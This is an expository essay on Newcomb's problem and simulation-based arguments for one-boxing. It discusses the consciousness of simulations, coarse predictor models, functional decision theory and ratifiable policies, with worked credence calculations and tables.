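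Philosophers also dispute whether the zombie's claim to be conscious is false. Katalin Balog has suggested that a zombie's word "conscious" refers to some physical or functional property it has. Chalmers replies by imagining a debate between Zombie Chalmers, who asserts that there are subjective qualities of experience, and Zombie Dennett, who denies it. He says Zombie Dennett is surely right. The dispute doesn't affect the choice of boxes. If Balog is right, the simulation's first premise is true, because the simulation is conscious in its own sense of the word. Its second premise is then false, and it still wrongly concludes that it is the person.

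### Demski and Leong

Another response is that who you could be should not depend on consciousness. Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Chris Leong debated this in a LessWrong thread, *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics*. Logical counterfactuals concern what would follow if your decision procedure gave a different answer from the one that logic guarantees it gives. Anthropics here means reasoning about who or where you are.

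Demski describes two ways to approach such problems. One is to choose a policy without considering what you have observed, so you never need to ask who you are. The other is to reason from your actual situation while suspecting that you may be in a simulation. Suppose you get a large pile of money only if you are the sort of agent who would take most of it but not all. With the pile in front of you, it is hard to see why you should leave any, unless you might be in the predictor's test. Demski had become more optimistic about the second approach because nobody had found a good enough version of the first.

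Leong disliked talk of being in a simulation for three reasons. First, functionalism is controversial, so it is cleaner to keep consciousness out of decision theory. Second, a predictor might forecast your choice perfectly from high-level facts about you, without creating anything conscious. Third, one simulation can serve for any number of people, so if a million clones face the problem and the predictor runs only one simulation, the chance that you are the simulation is tiny. Leong preferred to treat "you could be in a simulation" as a pretence or an analogy.

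Demski had a good answer to the third point, which some arithmetic makes clearer. If the predictor uses the one simulation to fill all million opaque boxes, your credence in being it is 1 in 1,000,001, but its choice is worth $1,000,000 to each of a million people. The expected gain in their total winnings from taking one box is

(1/1,000,001) × $1,000,000,000,000 − (1,000,000/1,000,001) × $1,000 ≈ $999,000.

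This assumes you care about all the clones equally. If you cared about only one of them, and would care about only one if you were the simulation, the first term would be about $1, and you should take both boxes. Demski also cited Jessica Taylor's result that causal reasoners who use thirding could always settle on the *ex ante* optimal policy, though they might settle on a worse one.

On the first two points, Demski was willing to say that any method of predicting you equally well is equally an instance of you, and hence equally conscious. One mind could be built to work out which processes it might be, and another to work out which processes depend on its choice. If their reasoning never differed, Demski saw little point in separating the two questions. Leong replied that the questions are different. In Leong's view, you should take account of everything linked to your decision when you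 choose how to decide, whether or not it is an agent, but that doesn't mean you could *be* any of those things. Leong thought Demski was switching between two senses in which a process might contain you. In the weak sense, working out what the process does involves working out what you do, while in the strong sense, the process contains a consciousness. Demski agreed that these are separate claims but proposed that they might turn out to coincide.

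Leong wanted a decision theory that takes a list of conscious beings as an input and works for any list. If your theory of consciousness proved wrong, you could replace it and keep the decision theory, and people who disagree about consciousness could agree on the decision theory. Leong's best argument was that this approach already includes Demski's as a special case, because one possible list contains everything that depends on your choice. Demski therefore could not claim to have the simpler approach just by refusing to consider other lists.

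Demski's best argument was that such a list lets arbitrary distinctions affect decisions. Whether a table is made of wood or metal should not matter to a decision, and Demski thought that replacing carbon with silicon should not matter either if the larger picture stayed the same. An arbitrary theory of consciousness could make that replacement matter. Demski also could not imagine what besides decision theory would settle which processes count as instances of you, and feared that without that link the question would stay open forever.

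Leong then offered a counterexample in which a predictor tells you that a box will give the same output as you. The box may be a device that always outputs "true", but as far as you know its output is linked to your choice, so on Demski's view you are in it. The predictor could also link the box to another person in a quite different situation, and the box would then seem to have two people's experiences at once.

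Demski retreated to a weaker claim, that anything linked to you contains you somewhere in its computation or in its past. A transcript of a conversation is not conscious, but you had to speak for your words to appear in it. Likewise, a predictor that picked a matching box must first have worked out what you would do. Leong accepted that anyone who read the predictor's code would see this, so he added a truth tester who vouches for the predictor without showing you how it works. Demski described an even harder case, in which the predictor tells you that your next head movement will match the orbit of a particular asteroid. The asteroid is surely not computing you. Demski suspected that the predictor forecast your movement first and then looked for an asteroid to match it, but could not say which kinds of dependence require a copy of you.

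Demski and Leong both made other concessions. Demski was agnostic about the view and had not heard anyone else at MIRI express such an extreme version of it. Demski was equally willing to narrow what counts as dependence or widen what counts as you, and thought Leong's approach was satisfactory for someone who was not trying to solve logical counterfactuals. Leong withdrew a charge that Demski's theory was inconsistent with the facts, and granted that the extra input complicates a decision theory and might limit what it can achieve.

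Demski's position does not show that you could be a zombie. If whatever depends on your choice is conscious, a faithful simulation is not a zombie. In that case Demski rejects the second premise of the argument from consciousness, as Neal does, but for many more kinds of process. If the simulation contains you only in the weak sense, you still know that you are conscious and it is not, and calling it a location does not change that. Leong's separation is therefore safer here. It doesn't commit Leong to two-boxing, since a decision theory other than CDT can give weight to processes linked to your choice without supposing that you might be one of them.

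### If you are not sure

Few people can be certain whether a detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious. Suppose you know that the predictor ran one. Let *q* be your credence that it is conscious, before you consider whether you are the person or the simulation. There are two possible locations for you if the simulation is conscious, and only one, the person, if it isn't.

The calculation matches the earlier one for doubt about whether the predictor ran a simulation at all. Your credence in being the simulation is *q*/(1 + *q*) on thirding, because the conscious case counts double and the total weight is 1 + *q*, and *q*/2 on halfing. CDT therefore recommends taking one box when

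*q* > 1/1000 for thirding, and *q* > 2/1001 ≈ 0.002 for halfing.

A causal reasoner who takes both boxes because they think simulations are not conscious must therefore be at least 99.8% sure of that on halfing, and 99.9% sure on thirding. With *q* at 10%, one-boxing is worth $90,000 more on thirding and $49,050 more on halfing. Someone who also doubts that the predictor ran a simulation can replace *q* with the product of the two credences. For example, if they are 20% confident that it ran one and 10% confident that such a simulation would be conscious, they should use 2%, which is still well above the thresholds of 0.2% on halfing and 0.1% on thirding.

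These thresholds are low because of the sizes of the prizes. If the clear box holds *K* dollars and the opaque box may hold *M*, the threshold is *K*/*M* on thirding and 2*K*/(*M* + *K*) on halfing. *M* is $1,000,000 throughout the table.

| Clear box holds | *q* needed to take one box, thirding | *q* needed to take one box, halfing |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| $10,000 | 1% | 2% |
| $100,000 | 10% | 18% |
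| $500,000 | 50% | 67% |
| $900,000 | 90% | 95% |

With $500,000 in the clear box, someone who thinks the simulation is 60% likely to be conscious should take one box if they accept the thirder position on the Sleeping Beauty problem, and both if they accept the halfer position. The decision then depends on both philosophy of mind and the Sleeping Beauty dispute.

Thirding raises your credence that the simulation is conscious from *q* to 2*q*/(1 + *q*), for example from 50% to 67%, just because there are more places you could be if it is. With a hundred simulations that are either all conscious or all not, a credence of 1% would rise to just over 50%. This is odd, because running more copies of a program seems a poor way to find out whether programs can be conscious. A thirder might reply that the rule is meant only for ordinary uncertainty about what the world contains, not for uncertainty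 about which philosophical theory is true. With the usual prizes and a single simulation, the choice of rule rarely matters.

People who are unsure whether the simulation is conscious also earn more. A faithful simulation of you shares your doubts, or has their functional equivalent, so it takes one box even if it is unconscious. The predictor then fills the opaque box, and you collect $1,000,000. Only people who are nearly certain that the simulation is unconscious leave with $1,000. As with the headache, the money gives them a motive to doubt this, but it isn't evidence that the simulation might be conscious.

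### What theories of consciousness imply

Theories of consciousness disagree about what *q* should be. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes, such as memory, planning and speech. Supporters usually define this broadcasting by what it does, so a faithful digital simulation of your brain would be conscious. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the causal structure of the physical hardware. Ordinary computer chips have too little of the right structure, so a simulation running on them would not have your experiences, however closely it followed your thoughts. A machine with different hardware might. Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on properties of living things, and that simulating a brain does not produce experience, just as simulating a storm does not make anything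 wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a version of this view in 2025. In the same year, the Cogitate Consortium published results from experiments it had designed with supporters of the first two theories, and these went against some predictions of each.

Philosophical arguments do not settle the matter either. Chalmers thinks his zombie twin is logically possible, but that in our world anything with the right organisation would be conscious, because otherwise your experience could fade as surgeons replaced your neurons with chips, while you still believed nothing had changed. A forum post, *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, takes the opposite side while still assuming that consciousness is physical. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson says that whether you should expect to wake up as a predictor's simulation seems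 to be an empirical question, but that nobody can answer it without taking a position on matters many people would rather leave outside science. Given this disagreement, it is hard to justify being 99.8% sure that a faithful simulation would be unconscious.

A predictor might be able to avoid the question by never running the simulation. *Outside the Box* (Stuart, 2020) describes work by Patrick Hayden and his doctoral student Noah Shutty at Stanford on counterfactual quantum computation, a way of learning the result of a computation without carrying it out. The idea comes from a thought experiment in which a physicist uses quantum effects to check that a bomb works without setting it off. If a predictor could use this method to learn what a simulation of you would choose, it would not need to create a conscious copy of you. You would then have no reason to think you were the copy, and Stuart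 concludes that Newcomb's paradox returns. This conclusion may depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, the computer does run the simulation in some branches, so a conscious copy of you may deliberate there. To revive the argument for one-boxing, you would also have to show that the copy's choice causes what the predictor learns in the branch where the person receives the money.

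## Coarse models that copy only how you decide

A predictor might reliably foresee which boxes you will take without simulating your whole mind. In Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?*, a perfect copy of you would draw whatever you drew on your whiteboard and feel the same wind on its face. In his notes on the essay, Soares replied that matching your drawings takes a copy of your whole mind, but matching a simple choice takes much less. He imagined a predictor, Omicron, the little sister of Omega (a common name for the predictor in Newcomb's problem). Omicron cannot predict what you will draw, but she can easily predict whether you will take one box. Her model of you is coarse, meaning it reproduces how you decide but leaves out most of your experience and memory.

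### A person and a decision algorithm

Soares distinguishes a person from their decision algorithm, the small part of them that turns a description of a problem into a choice. He counts Omicron's accurate reasoning about the algorithm's output as running the algorithm. On his view, the algorithm was therefore present before Omicron filled the box, although the person who felt the wind was not. He thinks that his algorithm, rather than he himself, controls what is in the box, and that he follows the algorithm.

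Soares compares this to two calculations. Suppose you use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331, and place a bet based on the answer. Later, Soares uses another calculator to check whether 1331 is prime, and one step is to check whether 7 divides it. It would be odd to say that his longer calculation caused your bet, even though it includes the short calculation you relied on. Soares thinks of himself as the longer calculation and of his decision algorithm as the shorter one.

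How much of a person the algorithm includes depends on how they decide. They might reduce a problem to its bare structure or let their latest train of thought settle it. Soares grants that much more of a person affects the choice when they are still wavering over Newcomb's problem and are sensitive to arguments they have just heard. So Omicron could use a very coarse model of someone with a settled rule, but might need something close to a full simulation of someone who is undecided.

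Carlsmith replied that he identifies with his full self. If a squid-person ten light-years away had his decision algorithm, he would feel that he was controlling something else very far away. Soares answered with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but either can safely catch a hare alone. If he and Carlsmith sat across a room and noticed they were playing this game, both would do the same short calculation and make the same choice. Soares says the calculation would control both of them, and neither would control the other. If they each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, their choices would no longer match, because the drawings would depend on details of each man that the other lacks.

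Carlsmith found the example useful, but could still imagine feeling that his own choice controlled what a good predictor of him would do. He expected the disagreement to become one about how best to talk, and was not attached to either way of talking. He may be right about the word "control". But the simulation argument for one-boxing requires that *you* might be in the model, and this doesn't follow from your algorithm being in it.

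### The wind on your face

Suppose you know that Omicron's model of you includes no room, no childhood memories and no feeling of wind on its face. You can feel the wind, so you are not the model. The two situations are subjectively distinguishable, and Bostrom's wider principle does not support the claim that you could be the model, because you know which of you has which experience. Functionalism also gives that claim little support, because the model leaves out most of the organisation of your mind.

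A faithful simulation would repeat the argument from consciousness, but Omicron's model need not include thoughts about the wind if the wind doesn't affect your choice. But if you reason that you can feel the wind, so you must be the person and should take both boxes, then the wind does affect your choice. Omicron has to account for this reasoning to predict you correctly. She might add one line to the model recording that you will notice your rich experience and draw this conclusion. The model then takes both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty.

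Carlsmith describes a similar effect. Suppose a light tells you that your copy has already chosen, and your copy saw no such light. Some people who see it will think that the copy's choice is now fixed and that they might as well defect. A difference in evidence weakens the match between the two choices only if someone acts on it, and a causal reasoner will act on anything that shows they are the person rather than the model.

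There are three ways to respond to the difficulty:

- You know that you are not the model, but the part of you that decides does not know whether it is in you or in the model.
- You are not in the model, but your algorithm is, and you should choose by considering everything the algorithm controls.
- You are not in the model, so your choice cannot affect the forecast, and you should take both boxes.

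### If the part that decides cannot tell

The part of you that decides might use only an abstract description of the problem, with two boxes, two prizes and a predictor. Omicron's model runs the same process on the same description. If "I" refers to this process when you ask what to do, you do not know whether you are the instance in the person or the one in the model. With equal credence in each, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing under CDT, as before. This response also handles the case of the twins in coloured shoes, because the colour does not affect how either twin decides.

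Cooper and colleagues suggest one possible justification for this, which is that whether you identify with something should depend only on how it behaves or functions. On this view, if you expect the predictor's forecast to match your act exactly, you should treat the forecast as an exact copy of you, even if the predictor never ran a literal simulation. The next section describes the formal theory they build on this idea.

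The response is plainly correct for some agents. A software agent might have one module that processes camera images and another that receives a short statement of the problem and chooses an act. If the second module never receives the images, it has no information about whether it is running in the agent or alone on Omicron's computer.

People do not seem to be built this way. You could ignore the wind when you choose, but you would still feel it, and people should normally use all their evidence about a question. Ignoring it would benefit you if Omicron foresaw that you would ignore it. This gives you a reason to acquire the habit before she examines you, but it gives a causal reasoner already in the room no reason to believe that they might be somewhere else.

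A defender can reply that the wind is not evidence of where you are. If you would act on the wind, Omicron's model includes a line that reports rich experience. The part that decides then receives the same report in you and in the model, so it cannot work out from the report where it is, just as O'Leary could not work out the time from his memory. This reply depends on a controversial theory of evidence, on which your evidence is the report and not the experience. Chalmers answered the sceptic about consciousness by saying that having an experience is itself evidence, and that answer is at least as plausible for wind.

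With such unequal prizes, it might seem enough to give the response a little credence. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that you are the deciding process and cannot tell where it is running. Your credence in being in the model is then 2.5%, and the expected gain from one-boxing is

0.025 × $1,000,000 − 0.975 × $1,000 = $24,025.

This calculation is legitimate if the response is a claim about what you are. If the response is only advice to disregard the wind, you have nothing to assign 5% to. You would have to decide whether to take the advice, and CDT gives you no reason to once you know you are the person.

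### What the algorithm controls

Soares's own response drops the claim that you might be the model. Yudkowsky took this approach in his 2010 timeless decision theory, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) developed it further. A functional decision theorist treats a choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome.

If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo each work out 6288 + 1048, both will show 7336 if they work properly, even though they may differ in design and neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two results "subjunctively depend" on the same function. They think that a predictor's model is related to you in the same way, whether it is a mental picture, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. An imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it. But if both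 calculators happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

Under functional decision theory, when you imagine taking one box, you therefore also imagine that the predictor foresaw it, so the expected payoffs are the same as under EDT. The two theories differ on the case of a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. The lesion does not model your reasoning, so under functional decision theory you should imagine that your chance of cancer is the same whether or not you smoke, and smoke if you enjoy it.

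As Cooper and colleagues explain, functional decision theory differs from the simulation argument because your choice influences both what you take and what the predictor forecasts, in a sense that is not ordinary causation. Under this theory, you should take one box even if you know that you are the person and that the model is unconscious and cares about nothing. Demski claims that whatever depends on you contains you, which would turn this back into a theory about where you are, but functional decision theory does not need that claim.

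Functional decision theory also has an implication that many one-boxers would dislike. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it foresees that you will leave the $1,000 behind when you see that both boxes are full. According to the theory, you should leave the $1,000 even when you can see the million, because people inclined to take the $1,000 almost always find the other box empty. Someone who might be a detailed simulation could say that the million in front of them might be simulated. You cannot say this if the predictor is Omicron, because its model of you does not see anything.

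Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory relative to CDT is that it lacks a good account of how to reason about logically impossible options. The theory needs one because your decision function has only one possible output for a given input, so at least one of the options you compare is logically impossible. People already reason about mathematical statements that may turn out to be impossible, which suggests that such an account could be found.

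It is also unclear when a forecast depends on your function. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) distinguishes twins, who use similar decision functions, from predictors, who take someone else's decision function as an input to their own. It also says that modelling a particular person's decision function is very similar to judging them by their reputation. But a reputation is a record of past behaviour, and a forecast based on records looks more like one based on bowling scores than like a twin. Yudkowsky represents an imperfect prediction by an arrow from your computation to the predictor's, labelled with the probability of each forecast given each choice. He calls his reasons for this "somewhat ad-hoc". Soares's response removes the question of whether you could be in the model, but it still requires a way to tell which models contain your algorithm.

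### Taking both boxes from Omicron

The simplest response is that Omicron's model is not a place where you could be. You know you are the person rather than the model, so if you reason causally, you should take both boxes. Omicron predicts this, and you get only $1,000.

On this view, what you should do can depend on details that do not affect the predictor's accuracy. Suppose Omega simulates you together with the room and the wind, Omicron leaves out the room and the wind, and both always predict your choice correctly. A causal reasoner who cares about the person being predicted will take one box from Omega and receive $1,000,000, but take both from Omicron and receive $1,000. Before the prediction, it would be worth paying up to $999,000 to have Omicron add the missing experience to her model.

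Carlsmith thinks differences like this should not matter. He considers a predictor that is accurate only when real money is at stake, and so could not follow your whims in a practice round with play money. He would still take one box, because he cares how well the forecast matches your choice under the real incentives. A causal reasoner can reply that the difference between Omega and Omicron is the one that matters. You might be Omega's simulation, so your choice might cause her forecast, but it cannot cause Omicron's. This reply is consistent, and anyone who takes both boxes from a predictor relying on church membership has already accepted the same reasoning.

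Two-boxing requires you to be very sure that you are dealing with Omicron. With the usual prizes, a credence of about 0.2% that the predictor ran a faithful simulation is enough to favour taking one box. If you had that much doubt, Omicron would foresee that you would take one box and fill it.

### A model with the opposite goals

In another online discussion, Leong argued that an accurate simulation only has to make the same decisions as you. It could differ in every other way, even being an "anti-rational agent with the opposite utility function". Suppose you want as much money as possible and take whichever option you expect to bring you the most. A simulation might want you to have as little as possible but always take the option it expects to serve that goal worst, so it would make the same choices as you.

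One commenter objected that this is a perverse way to describe the model, like describing an ordinary sphere as one turned inside out, with its surface moved inwards by twice the radius. We describe real agents as pursuing goals with some errors because this is usually simple and nearly accurate. If a model makes an error every time, it is simpler to say that it has your goals.

The objection is convincing for a very small model, where only its choices could show which goals it has. A larger model might have other parts that reveal its goals, for example by making long-term plans to impoverish you. Leong's main point still holds in either case, because a model that matches your choices need not match you in anything else. You know that you want the money, so you could tell that you were not a model that hated your having it. The simulation argument would also lose its sixth premise, that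 you would care about the person even if you were the model.

The proposal that you should identify with whatever behaves or functions as you do is ambiguous, because Leong's model behaves as you do but functions differently. The argument that the deciding part of you cannot tell where it is requires the same process in both places, so matching behaviour is not enough. Functional decision theory requires only that the model's answer match yours for a reason, such as the predictor having worked out what you would do and built the model accordingly. The processes can differ, just as the answers of two differently designed calculators can depend on the same sum.

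### A friend who imagines being you

A predictor could be a friend who forecasts your choice by imagining being you in front of the boxes. According to the simulation theory of mind reading (Luca Barlassina and Robert Gordon, *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997), people often predict each other this way. To anticipate a chess opponent's move, you imagine having her beliefs and goals, use your own decision-making mechanism to reach a decision, and attribute that decision to her. The rival view is that people apply an unspoken theory of how minds work.

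Suppose your friend fills the opaque box based on such an exercise. Unlike Omicron's model, the exercise happens in a conscious brain, and it may include an image of the room and even of the wind. Gordon also holds that when you imagine being another person, Mr Tees, in his own situation, "I" refers to Mr Tees within your imagination. This might suggest that you could be the person your friend is imagining.

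Gordon's claim about how your friend represents you does not imply that there is a second thinker who can wonder whether they are you. The only person having the experience is your friend, who has their own memories and knows that they are imagining. The encyclopedia calls the result a pretend decision, an imperfect copy that does not lead to action as a real decision would. If such imaginings were places where you could be, five friends wondering what you would do would create five of them. Splitting your credence equally among those five and your real location would make you 5/6 confident that you existed only in someone's imagination, which is unreasonable to believe while looking around a room.

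The idea that only the deciding part of you is uncertain is harder to reject. Your friend's mechanism may process the imagined beliefs much as it processes real ones, and it may be the same kind of mechanism as yours. The philosopher Jane Heal points out that people could instead have two mechanisms that follow the same principles, one for real beliefs and one for imagined ones. This possibility should not matter here, because Omicron's computer also shares your principles but not your brain.

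The imagined decision may not be yours, though. The philosophers Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft argue that people's real beliefs and desires influence what they decide in imagination. A friend who is a convinced two-boxer may imagine you taking both boxes because the friend would. Even if the friend avoids this, you would have to accept that with five such friends, the process making your decision is probably in someone else's head, which is a lot to concede for a causal justification of one-boxing.

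Functional decision theory handles the friend more easily. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent in effect has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind, but they don't suggest that the agent might be the twin. Under their theory, you should take one box if your friend's imagining follows your reasoning closely enough. If the friend only remembers that you never turn down free money, the case for one-boxing is much weaker. Real friends probably use both imagination and remembered habits. Barlassina and Gordon give the example of Little Jimmy, a boy who is happy every time he finds a dollar. You can predict his mood from that rule alone, but putting yourself in his place may help you notice exceptions.

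Cooper and colleagues mention this literature but say its relation to self-locating belief is unclear because its aims are so different. The example of the friend suggests that one can predict people by simulating them, in an ordinary sense of the word, without giving them any reason to doubt who they are.

### Removing the detail step by step

The three responses differ most clearly if we start with a full emulation and remove detail in stages. Suppose you are in a green room with a breeze, and you care about the person. At each stage, you know how the predictor works, and its forecast is accurate enough to make one-boxing profitable. The table shows what each response recommends.

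| What the predictor uses | The deciding part cannot tell where it is | The algorithm controls the forecast | You must be unable to tell that you are the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full emulation of you and the room | One box | One box | One box |
| The same, but the walls are another colour, and you don't know which colour is real | One box | One box | One box |
| The same, but with no breeze | One box | One box | Both |
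| Only the beliefs, goals and reasoning that bear on the choice | One box | One box | Both |
| A shortcut that proves what the reasoning will conclude | Both | One box | Both |
| A record of how people from your church chose | Both | Usually both | Both |

Yudkowsky uses wall colours to explain why a predictor can leave details out of its model. He imagines a million simulations of an agent called Andy, in rooms of every colour except green. If 999 in every 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, the predictor can be 99.9% confident that the real Andy, in a green room, will too. This works as long as Andy doesn't know that green marks the real room, since he might then treat the colour as a reason to choose differently. Whether you could be the model likewise depends on whether you know that some detail marks the real situation.

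If a predictor's emulation of you is complete except for the breeze you feel, and you know the breeze is missing, then you know that you are not in the emulation. So if you could be in a model only when you can't tell that you aren't, a single missing detail rules the model out once you know about it, however trivial the detail is. Whether you could be in the emulation then depends on what you know about the predictor's method as well as on how detailed the emulation is. If the predictor left out the breeze without telling you, you could still be in the emulation for all you knew, and a causal reasoner should take one box.

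If only the deciding part of you has to be uncertain, the predictor can leave out the breeze, the room and your childhood, as long as it keeps the steps of your decision. Yudkowsky's example of a shortcut is the young Gauss, whose teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw at once that the answer was 5050, without adding them one by one. The process that decides is still there if a predictor similarly skips a few digressions, but not if it derives your choice without weighing any of your reasons.

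There may be no exact point at which this happens. In the discussion with Leong, a commenter described replacing a person's neurons one by one with tiny machines, moving the system into software, and then replacing parts of the software with theorems about it. The commenter concluded that decision theory cannot have one rule for you and another for simulations of you, just as it cannot have separate rules for dogs and other things when some animals are borderline cases. Leong was willing to accept a fuzzy boundary. That seems enough, because a fuzzy boundary still leaves clear cases on either side, such as a full emulation, which follows your steps, and a church register, which does not. With the usual prizes, a causal reasoner who accepts this response should take one box even in doubtful cases, unless they are almost certain that the model does not follow their steps.

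Functional decision theory treats a valid proof about your reasoning the same way as a full emulation of you. Gauss's shortcut and the long addition must give the same answer, and in the same way, the proof would have to come out differently if your reasoning did. The church register is different, because other people's choices are normally only statistical evidence about yours, but this depends on why they chose as they did. Yudkowsky imagines two people, Mary and Norman, who each work out whether chewing gum would be best for them. If you replace both names with "I", they are doing the same computation. If the people at your church chose by the same reasoning you are using now, the register records your algorithm's output, and functional decision theory recommends taking one box. If they chose as they did because of their upbringing, it recommends taking both.

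## Credences fitted to dependence instead of experience

The responses to Omicron all started from how the predictor works to determine whether you could be in its model. One can instead start from how closely a forecast follows your choice and derive how confident you should be that you are the forecast. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal reasoner can always find beliefs about who they are that make the *ex ante* optimal policy acceptable, even if nobody simulates anyone. If so, you could take one box from Omicron without giving up CDT.

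A policy, in this framework, gives a probability for each act you might choose. Always taking one box is a policy, and so is tossing a coin. A dependant is any part of the world whose acts depend on your policy, such as a predictor, a twin or a simulation. Its dependence function, F, gives the probability of its act for each policy you might follow. Let *p* be the probability that you take one box. A predictor that simulates you perfectly fills the opaque box with probability F(*p*) = *p*, while one that ignores you fills it with a probability that doesn't vary with *p*. The person who opens the boxes also counts as a dependant, with F(*p*) = *p*. The function doesn't include why the dependant's acts depend on your policy, so a predictor that runs a simulation can have the same function as one that is equally accurate by another method.

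Under CDT, the best act can depend on what you expect your counterparts to do, and that depends on your own policy. Cooper and colleagues therefore look for ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if, when you expect to follow it everywhere, no act has better expected effects than the ones it selects. When Neal's predictor ran three simulations, taking one box with probability 0.99983 was ratifiable.

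### When every dependant is an exact copy

In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed that, for exact copies, every *ex ante* optimal policy is ratifiable for a causal reasoner who uses thirding. The result Demski cited in the debate with Leong is much the same and applies to agents that do not remember their earlier decisions.

The proof relies on small changes of policy. Suppose you start to take some act slightly more often, wherever you are. You can find the change in expected payoff by multiplying the expected number of times you choose at each place by the gain from changing a single choice there, and adding up the results. Thirding makes your credence in being at each place proportional to that expected number. The total is therefore the expected gain under CDT, multiplied by the expected number of choices overall. If a policy is optimal, no small change can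 raise the expected payoff, so no other act can look better under CDT.

Cooper and colleagues apply this to a predictor that is only 75% accurate. It fills the opaque box with probability 3/4 if you take one box and 1/4 if you take both, so one-boxing is worth $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor decides at random whether to fill the box. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates you and does what the simulation's choice requires. You could then be the person after heads, the person after tails, or the simulation after tails. Thirding gives each a credence of 1/3, and the expected gain from one-boxing under CDT is

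(1/3) × $1,000,000 − (2/3) × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

Halfing gives the simulation a credence of only 1/4 and puts the gain from one-boxing at $249,250. With the usual prizes, both rules favour taking one box, but they can disagree if the clear box holds more. If it holds $400,000, one-boxing is still the better policy, averaging $750,000 against $650,000 for two-boxing. A causal reasoner who uses thirding expects to gain $66,667 by taking one box, but one who uses halfing expects to lose $50,000 by doing so and takes both.

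The rule that leads to the best policy depends on the decision theory, so this is not by itself an argument for thirding. An EDT reasoner already counts the effects of both the person's choice and the simulation's, so combining EDT with thirding gives too much weight to the case where the coin landed tails. The table shows how much the clear box can hold before each kind of reasoner should take both boxes from this predictor.

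| How you decide | Take one box if the clear box holds less than |
|---|---|
| *Ex ante* optimal policy | $500,000 |
| CDT with thirding | $500,000 |
| CDT with halfing | $333,333 |
| EDT with halfing | $500,000 |
| EDT with thirding | $666,667 |

Someone who chose a credence about who they are only because it led to the best policy would first have to choose a decision theory, which is a strange way to answer that question.

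### Imagining simulations

Most twins and predictors are not exact copies of anyone. One approach in the paper is to imagine that a dependant runs N separate simulations of you and applies a rule to their choices. If this reproduces the dependence function, you can replace the dependant with the N simulations, use thirding, and rely on the earlier result.

This works only for some dependence functions. Write *q* for 1 − *p*. The probability that the simulations make any particular series of choices is a product of *p*s and *q*s. Whatever rule the dependant applies, F must then be a sum of such products, and each coefficient must be zero or more because it comes from adding probabilities. Cooper and colleagues prove that the converse also holds. You can therefore imagine a dependant as running simulations exactly when its dependence function is a polynomial in the probabilities of your acts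 that can be written without negative coefficients. For the 75% predictor,

F(*p*) = 1/4 + *p*/2 = (3/4)*p* + (1/4)*q*.

You can interpret the coefficients as a mechanism in which the predictor simulates you once, then fills the box with probability 3/4 if the simulation takes one box and 1/4 if it takes both.

Dorothea and Theodora, the twins with differently coloured shoes, return in a harder example. This time Theodora takes sleeping medication that stops her forming new memories, and she wakes twice to make her decision. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. The payoffs for Dorothea are as before, so cooperating costs her 2 and Theodora's cooperation is worth 3 to her. Theodora reasons much as Dorothea does but is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, then each time Theodora wakes she cooperates with probability

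F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

This rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when she always cooperates. The negative coefficient disappears if we rewrite the function as

F(*p*) = (1/6)*q*³ + (1/2)*pq*² + (5/2)*p*²*q* + (5/6)*p*³.

Dorothea can now imagine that Theodora simulates her three times at each awakening, then has a 5/6 chance of doing what the majority of those simulations did and otherwise does the opposite. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so thirding gives her a credence of 6/7 in being a simulation.

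If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only if the other two at that awakening disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). It then raises the probability that Theodora cooperates by 2/3, and this helps only if Theodora also cooperates at her other awakening. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore

(6/7) × 3 × (2/3) × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × F(*p*) − (1/7) × 2.

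This is zero at *p* ≈ 0.88, where Dorothea is indifferent and so has no reason to change her policy. That policy is also *ex ante* optimal, but she can be content with other policies too.

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Ratifiable? | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | Yes | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | Yes | 2.19 |
| 1 | No | 2.08 |

Always cooperating is not ratifiable, because no single simulation can change a unanimous vote, so cooperating would only lower the real Dorothea's payoff. Always defecting is ratifiable for the same reason. Cooperating with probability 0.36 is also ratifiable, even though it has the lowest expected payoff of any policy. One could exclude it as unstable, since if Dorothea expected to cooperate slightly more often than that, cooperating would look better and she would move towards 0.88. But this would not exclude always defecting, which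 is stable. Dorothea's beliefs are compatible with the best policy but also with worse ones, so she needs a further rule to choose it, just as the participants with three simulations did.

Some dependants respond in ways that no fixed number of simulations can reproduce. For example, a dependant with F(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) is certain to act if you randomise evenly and certain not to act if you always make the same choice. But even if you randomise evenly, all N simulations might choose alike. Simulations of someone who always makes that choice would give the same result, so the dependant could not be certain to act.

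One can approximate any continuous dependence function as closely as one likes by imagining more simulations. In a second version of the twins example, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, and Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability √(0.8*p* + 0.1). A square root is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations reproduces this function exactly. Dorothea does best by always intending to cooperate, which gives her 2.9 on average, compared with 2.1 if she always intends to defect. With enough imagined simulations at each awakening, cooperating is her only ratifiable policy.

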